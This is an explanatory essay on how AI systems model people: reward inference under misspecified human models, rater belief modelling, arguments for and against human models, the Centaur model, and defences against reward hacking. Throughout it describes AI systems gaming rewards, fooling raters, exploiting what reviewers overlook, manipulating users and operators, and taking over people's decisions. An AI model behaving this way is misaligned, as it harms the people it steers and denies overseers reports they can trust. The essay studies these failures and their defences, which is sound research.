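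A rough model of the person's bias often helped. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength frequently outperformed the noisily rational model. Confusing one form of short-sightedness with another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one required a precise model of the bias.

### How small errors become large ones

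Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct human model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Their first theorem shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to an inferred reward that is about as wrong as possible.

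The proof relies on a person with a very peculiar bias. Suppose someone sets a dial to 0.37152. Their behaviour matches the noisily rational model, except that if they had one particular reward function, they would be enormously attracted to settings extremely close to 0.37152. That range is so narrow that the exception hardly changes their overall behaviour. But to an observer who knows about the exception, the setting is overwhelming evidence for that reward function, which an observer using the noisily rational model would miss.

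Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their second theorem rules this case out. It requires that behaviour respond smoothly and consistently to reward. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c)·D

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour in the situations they encounter, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. If people with different rewards behave almost identically, as the far-sighted drivers did, c is close to zero and the guarantee is worthless. The paper also gives a simple navigation problem that breaks the smoothness condition.

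Another result gives an upper bound on D for short-sighted people, but the bound can be extremely loose. Suppose there are five possible actions, rewards are at most 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.9 while the model assumes 0.99. The formula then guarantees only that D is below 900, whereas guessing among the five actions at random would give a D of at most 1.6.

The experiments were more encouraging than these formulas. In three grid worlds and three versions of a spacecraft-landing game, errors in the inferred reward grew with errors in the human model, without sudden jumps. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game, who often crashed because they didn't properly account for gravity. A program trained to imitate them served as the "true" human. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

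This test was quite forgiving because each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for strange conclusions. The human model also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas in practice researchers might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate prove a general rule for when a wrong human model does no harm. For a model that would give an acceptable answer if it were correct, using it is safe exactly when the person's real behaviour matches what the model would predict for a reward function equivalent to the person's own. Two reward functions count as equivalent if, for example, they rank all policies in the same order. Functions do this when they differ only by a positive scale factor, by the potential-based bonuses that Ng and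 colleagues proved safe, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average.

Under the noisily rational model, misjudging how randomly someone acts is therefore harmless if the error is the same for every choice. Suppose a woman values cake 2 points more than salad, and θ, the parameter for how reliably she picks the better option, is 1. She picks cake 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that θ is 2 infers a difference of only 1 point but still ranks cake first. However, if she chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening, an observer who uses a single value of θ will underestimate the strength of her evening preferences relative to her morning ones, and may misjudge which are stronger.

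*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to people who are slightly mistaken about their goal. If a person behaves in every environment like a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour would. A procrastinator probably doesn't meet this condition, because no single reward function close to the true one would explain both making plans and failing to carry them out.

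A wrong discount factor can do much more damage, and the potential-based bonuses help to explain why. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95 and the observer assumes 0.96. To the observer, a bonus of 960 points for entering some state and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it cancel out, so reward functions with and without them fit the behaviour equally well. For the person, a bonus of 950 would cancel the penalty. The observer may therefore add a real incentive of 10 points to enter the state, or 100 points if the bonus and penalty are ten times larger. Prior knowledge can prevent this. For example, an observer who knows that only the food itself matters can rule out these bonuses.

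Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of such errors. They call a human model ε-robust if every reward function that could be inferred with it from the person's behaviour is within a distance ε of the true one. Their distance runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies identically. They criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a huge squared distance but changes no decision, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for eating cake are very close but lead to opposite choices. Using their own distance, they conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

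The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they ask different questions. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function compatible with the data, while Hong and colleagues tested a few plausible biases with a narrow set of rewards. A designer who can restrict the possible rewards in advance has reason to be more optimistic than one who wants to discover everything a person values.

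### Drivers who overlook ice

Attention is another source of error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan around only some of the objects on the road. A driver pays attention to an object if doing so improves the plan enough to justify the mental effort, or if habit makes the object stand out. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may habitually overlook ice.

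The first experiment used 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. With 125 trips per driver, the method accurately estimated the habits of noticing or ignoring ice and cones. It was less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that nearly every driver watches for them and the habit rarely shows. The second experiment used ten real traffic scenes from Waymo's data and 215 simulated drivers. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover three habits related to how other vehicles were moving.

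They also fitted standard IRL to the trips of a driver who overlooked ice, using a made-up reward for driving over ice to explain the trips. The fit was poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the IRL version mostly crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach its destination. A designer can take a poor fit like this as a warning that the human model is wrong, but Alice's paper and the 99 days of boring work show that a reasonable fit doesn't prove the model is right.

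Banerjee and colleagues avoided the cake problem by assuming they knew the drivers' rewards. If both the reward and the habits were unknown, a driver who crosses ice might be careless or might enjoy sliding. The study also had no human drivers, so it is unclear whether 12 minutes would be enough for a person whose attention shifts during a trip.

### What the evaluator thought had happened

A model of people who rate an AI system also has to include what they believe the system did, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes. It may have to be accurate enough to predict when raters will be fooled, as they were by a robot hand that only seemed to have grasped a ball.

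Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the hand has grasped the ball gives a rating of 0.9. A program that ignores beliefs learns that the misleading pose is worth 0.9. A program that knows the 90% figure can solve

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × M = 0.9

and correctly finds that a miss, M, is worth 0. If the program assumes that the evaluator was only 80% sure, it concludes that M is 0.5. If it assumes 95%, it concludes that M is −1. The more convincing the illusion, the more each percentage point matters. If the evaluator is completely fooled, the rating contains no information about misses at all, and only a second camera or another source of evidence can help.

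*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses biased ratings of language models by adjusting, for each response, how rational the program assumes the judgement to be. Earlier methods lowered the assumed rationality of every judgement made in situations where people tend to make mistakes, which also discounted the judgements of people who had avoided the mistake.

Such an adjustment could overcorrect. Suppose 70 of 100 evaluators prefer a long answer because it really is better. To correct for a suspected bias towards length, the program might set the rationality parameter to 0.4 for choices of the long answer and leave it at 1 for choices of the short one. Choices of the long answer then initially have a total weight of 70 × 0.4 = 28, against 30 for the short one, so the program learns to assign the short answer a higher reward. To set the parameter correctly,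 the designer needs evidence of how strong the bias is, such as ratings of answers whose quality is already known.

### How accurate the model has to be

If a robot only has to copy someone in familiar conditions, its model of that person can be quite crude, because good predictions are enough. To act on the person's behalf in new conditions, the robot should have a model that includes the main types of bias affecting the choices it learns from and is roughly right about how randomly the person acts in different situations. The exact strength of a bias often matters less. Where a small error could reverse the inferred preference, as with the nearly fooled evaluator, better evidence helps more than better modelling.

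The errors are also harder to notice than errors in a model used only for prediction. When the search robot wrongly predicted that distrustful people would do the opposite of what it said, its task reward fell by 98 points, which a designer could have measured. An assistant that infers the wrong goal can score perfectly on that goal while failing the person, so its score would not reveal the error.

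People also change while the program collects data on them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning what works, and notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed people follow a fixed rule. A beginner's early choices may reflect what they haven't tried more than what they like.

An assistant can reduce the risk by keeping several models of the person and choosing actions that are acceptable under all of them. Suppose that on day six it thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice doesn't care about her paper and a 10% chance that she is a procrastinator who values finishing at 20 points. If a reminder would get the procrastinator to finish but would annoy an indifferent Alice by half a point, its expected value is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.55. Sending it makes sense even though Alice probably doesn't care about the paper. Cancelling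 the project would gain little if she is indifferent and could lose 20 points if she isn't.

An assistant that is uncertain about a person's reward can also have an incentive to steer them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can replace someone's behaviour with the pursuit of a new goal. Suppose the person gets 0.3 points a day when left alone. Under the assistant's influence, they would pursue something trivially easy that is worth 1 point a day if it is what they really want, and 0.295 points by their original standards. If the assistant gives the new goal a 1% chance of being genuine, influencing the person is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.295 ≈ 0.302 points a day, slightly more than leaving them alone.

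A perfectly accurate human model would remove that mistake, but the assistant would still have an incentive to take over the person's decisions. If the person pursues their real goals imperfectly, the assistant can score higher by pursuing those goals for them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination, so taking over counts as an improvement.

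## The proposal to build AI without models of people

An assistant can have an incentive to take over a person's decisions even if its model of that person is perfectly accurate. One response is to leave the model out. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged researchers to put more effort into safe designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, that don't model people. They use "human model" to mean any learned model of what people value, approve of or do. They didn't call for an end to research on systems with such models, and they said their arguments weren't decisive.

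### Checking the plans for a city

Their main argument concerns how people check a system's work. Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design public transport for a new city. They first test it on invented cities, some of them outlandish, and the designs look good and come with sensible supporting figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no model of people, because reviewers can judge only whether a design looks good to them. A system that has learned what people approve of may have designed for their approval at the expense of good transport.

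The reviewers' approval could then be much weaker evidence that a design is good. Suppose 20 of a system's 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so an approved design has a 69% chance of being good. If the system has learned which flaws reviewers overlook, and 60% of its bad designs get past them, they approve 18 good designs and 48 bad ones, and the chance falls to 27%.

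Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They acknowledge that leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem. Engineers who reject a flawed design will change the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws reviewers miss. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure within the system, which acts much more often.

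They also worry that a bug such as a reversed sign could make a system maximise the opposite of what people want, which would be worse than maximising something abstract, such as the number of puzzles solved. A model of people would also help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate its operators. In their words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." And if a system cares about satisfying people's values, outsiders could influence it by threatening those values.

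Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think models of people increase the second risk only slightly.

Even a simple model of a person can make manipulation possible. The table-clearing robot arm's planner modeled trust as a single number, and that was enough for it to choose to drop bottles.

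### What people would give up

A system that knows nothing about people is hard to use. It could prove theorems, but someone would have to turn a wish for a better city into a precise problem for it to solve. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicitly written goals usually omit something people care about, which is one reason researchers want systems to infer goals from people. Some tasks require a model of people. An app that encourages people to brush their teeth, for example, has to predict whether a prompt will work.

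The proposal therefore suits work that requires no psychology, such as predicting a protein's structure from its chemical sequence, much better than it suits sales and marketing, which depend on psychology. But even abstract tasks can reveal something about people, because a set of puzzles contains information about whoever designed it.

Human oversight conflicts more directly with the proposal. If people judge only results, such as whether a proof is valid, their feedback can be almost independent of human psychology. If they also judge how the system reached its results, they may catch dangerous reasoning earlier, but their feedback contains a lot of information about what people notice and approve of. Critics of the proposal expect close supervision to reduce the risk more than keeping the system ignorant of people would. Its defenders reply that it is easier to check that a system isn't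 thinking about people at all than to distinguish its helpful thoughts about them from manipulative ones.

Keeping an AI ignorant of people might also protect them only for a while. A very capable system with its own goals would have reasons to learn about the people who control its resources, and it might learn quickly. By the time it did, it would have had little training in what people want.

### What language models learn unasked

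In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested steering research away from methods that produce models of people by default. They wrote that a system trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on text and video made by people. Language models were instead trained on text written by people.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. *Base models*, which have learned only to predict text, predicted the responses better with each new generation. Further training to turn them into assistants made the predictions worse. In the Qwen family, the effect size of this loss grew from 0.02 in Qwen2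 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small by the usual standards.

This loss is a weak safeguard. The test measures whether a model assigns high probability to people's actual answers. An assistant trained to reason correctly may do worse on it and still be able to work out what would persuade someone. The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a few simulated users started as a safety-trained assistant.

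More reassuringly, descriptions of individual participants, including their age, nationality and questionnaire scores, barely improved the models' predictions. The models seem to have learned more about people in general than about how to use a profile of one person.

Developers could try to filter psychology out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a filter for knowledge about biological threats. A blocklist flags suspicious documents, and a small language model then checks them, using an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed for training. This kind of filtering can remain effective even when someone deliberately retrains the model on the missing subject, a result that *DETER* (2026) cites. But knowledge about biological threats is concentrated in technical documents, whereas novels, product reviews and online arguments all show how people react to one another.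 Removing all of these would probably leave a model that could hardly hold a conversation.

### Centaur

Some researchers instead want AI to model people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The training added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number and took about five days.

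The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of training. It typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. These figures are geometric means calculated from the reported scores. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than the original Llama when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling game, or switched to logic problems, which its training had not included.

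Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. If a person switches once in 100 rounds between two slot machines, a program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once after the first round, but it will never switch when it plays alone. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play alone in a game where the better machine became the worse one halfway through, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur didn't. Binz's group had reported human-like exploration and scores in the same type of game, so the result seems to depend on how researchers measure it.

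Critics also suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with a command to always answer "J". Centaur largely did not follow the command and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. When the researchers left only the earlier choices in the text, Centaur still beat those models in two of the four experiments. However, it predicted choices better with the full text, so it must have been using some of the other information.

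*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides evidence against a pure shortcut. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then replaced the details of what participants saw, and of the feedback they received, with generic wording. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance. With suitable training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. But in 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models beat the best model that had received no such training.

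Critics also question what such a model can explain. *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* (University of Bristol) reports that Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour well doesn't explain it, and that simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

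The lack of an explanation matters to psychologists, but a system can steer someone without one if it can predict which message leads to which choice. The failures in unaided play are more worrying for a designer who wants to put such a model into a reward function. A planner looks several steps ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into it, which is also how Namazova's group ran Centaur. The planner also searches through unusual actions, where the model is least reliable, so a system planning with Centaur would probably find many errors to exploit.

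### Why accuracy solves only half the problem

Stronger optimisation makes such errors more harmful. Suppose a human model greatly overrates one message in every 1,000. A system that compares 10 random messages has a 1% chance of finding one, while a system that compares 10,000 is almost certain to. Improving the model reduces the number of overrated messages, so greater accuracy does help prevent the system from exploiting the model's errors.

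Steering is different because it doesn't depend on a mistake. For example, an app might earn reward for how satisfied a lonely man will be with his evenings, on a scale from 0 to 10. A crude model of him assumes that his survey answers are accurate and that his standards never change. An accurate model corrects both assumptions.

| Plan | Crude forecast | Accurate forecast | True value by his present standards |
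|---|---|---|---|
| Help him arrange to see friends | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Send a joke just before each survey | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Persuade him to expect nothing better than evenings alone | 3 | 9 | 3 |

With the crude model, the app sends him jokes. He answers cheerfully, but his evenings stay at 4. With the accurate model, the app persuades him to expect less, which is the worst of the three plans by his present standards. The model correctly forecasts that he will sincerely report a 9. Better psychology can't fix this because the model has no error to correct.

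The designer can fix this by changing the reward to score every plan by the man's present standards. The app with the accurate model then helps him see his friends, but the app with the crude model would still send jokes. The designer therefore needs both an accurate model and a suitable reward. Any penalty on changing people's preferences also requires an accurate model, because the penalty depends on a forecast of the change.

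But the man's present standards won't always be the right ones. If he had given up on friendship, he might later be grateful to an app that raised his expectations. An accurate model can predict that gratitude, but the designer still has to decide whether it should count.

Keeping the model crude doesn't reliably prevent steering either. The app in this example overlooks persuasion only because it plans with a model in which standards never change. A system that learns by trial and error could discover persuasion by accident and repeat it because the ratings improved, without an explicit model of the man.

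### The case for richer models

Some researchers think AI systems need a much better understanding of people to act in line with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the noisily rational model misses people's systematic mistakes, and that any list of known biases may leave out important ones. It favours *resource-rational* models, which assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. For example, someone who follows a habit instead of comparing every option may be saving effort. Such models can suggest new kinds of mistakes to test for, and they give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer.

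Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this approach may also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A cake-hater who always picks cake by mistake would be using her mental effort very poorly, so under a resource-rational model the likelier explanation is that she likes cake. This seems reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what counts as roughly rational, and the proof shows that an observer needs an assumption of this kind.

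They also object to putting all of a person's values on one scale, as a reward of the form R_task + λ·R_human does. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. The paper proposes a model in which people evaluate the options by several separate values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. A fixed λ sets the trade-off in advance, but a system with this model could recognise that someone hasn't settled on one and ask them about it.

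Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want richer models, but they don't want systems simply to maximise the preferences those models infer. They want each system to follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. One such standard could forbid an app from lowering a lonely man's expectations, no matter how satisfied this would make him. The app would need a model of his expectations to detect when it was breaking that rule.

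This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that ignorance alone will keep a system harmless, but it does not answer the argument about independent audits. A system that understands people well enough to follow such a standard may also be able to predict which violations its overseers will miss. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well people can supervise a system that understands them.

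### Defences against gaming

A designer can make a system rely less on a reward when it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several estimators of each action's value and collects several ratings of each action from simulated raters. The more the estimators or the ratings disagree, the less the reward counts. In tests on simple grids, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Safety violations stayed near zero when the ratings contained 10% to 30% random noise.

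The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. In the example of the lonely man, it would discourage the jokes if some estimators did not equate a cheerful answer with a good evening. If all of them were trained on the same misleading surveys, they would give the same wrong value and the method would not discourage the jokes. It would also fail to discourage persuasion, because accurate estimators would all predict a 9.

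Developers can also monitor for gaming during training. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors for computer games, simulated robots and similar tasks. Some compare the reward used in training with a separate measure of the true objective and raise an alarm when the two diverge. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the cases of gaming, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The researchers' countermeasures reduced gaming by up to 54.6% in controlled tests and lowered performance by 9.1%, but the trade-offs were harder to manage in realistic conditions.

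A game's final score can serve as the true objective. Designers rarely have such a measure for trust or fatigue, and if they did, they would probably have put it in the reward. They can still test the evaluator by changing something that shouldn't affect its score. The app's designer could send a joke before a random half of the surveys. If the answers after a joke averaged 8 and the others 4, the survey would be measuring more than the quality of the man's evenings. Such a test finds only the errors the designer thinks to look for, and it wouldn't detect persuasion, because the man, once persuaded, would give a sincere 9 with or without a joke.

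Outcomes that the system has never trained on can reveal both kinds of gaming. A count of the evenings he spends with friends would show no improvement from either the jokes or the persuasion. In a real case, customers rated the shopping assistants described earlier about equally until they learned whether their purchases met their needs. But this kind of check is no longer independent if engineers keep changing the system until it passes. If each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent flawed versions will pass. Engineers can reduce this risk by saving some outcomes for a single final test.

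Limiting how far ahead a system plans removes the reward for slow steering. It does less against fast steering, since the manipulative chatbots needed only one or two turns of conversation. If persuading the lonely man took a month and made his ratings worse at first, an app that planned one week ahead would gain no reward by starting. The same limit would stop the app from encouraging him to join a choir if the first few rehearsals were awkward. It would do nothing about the jokes, which work within minutes.
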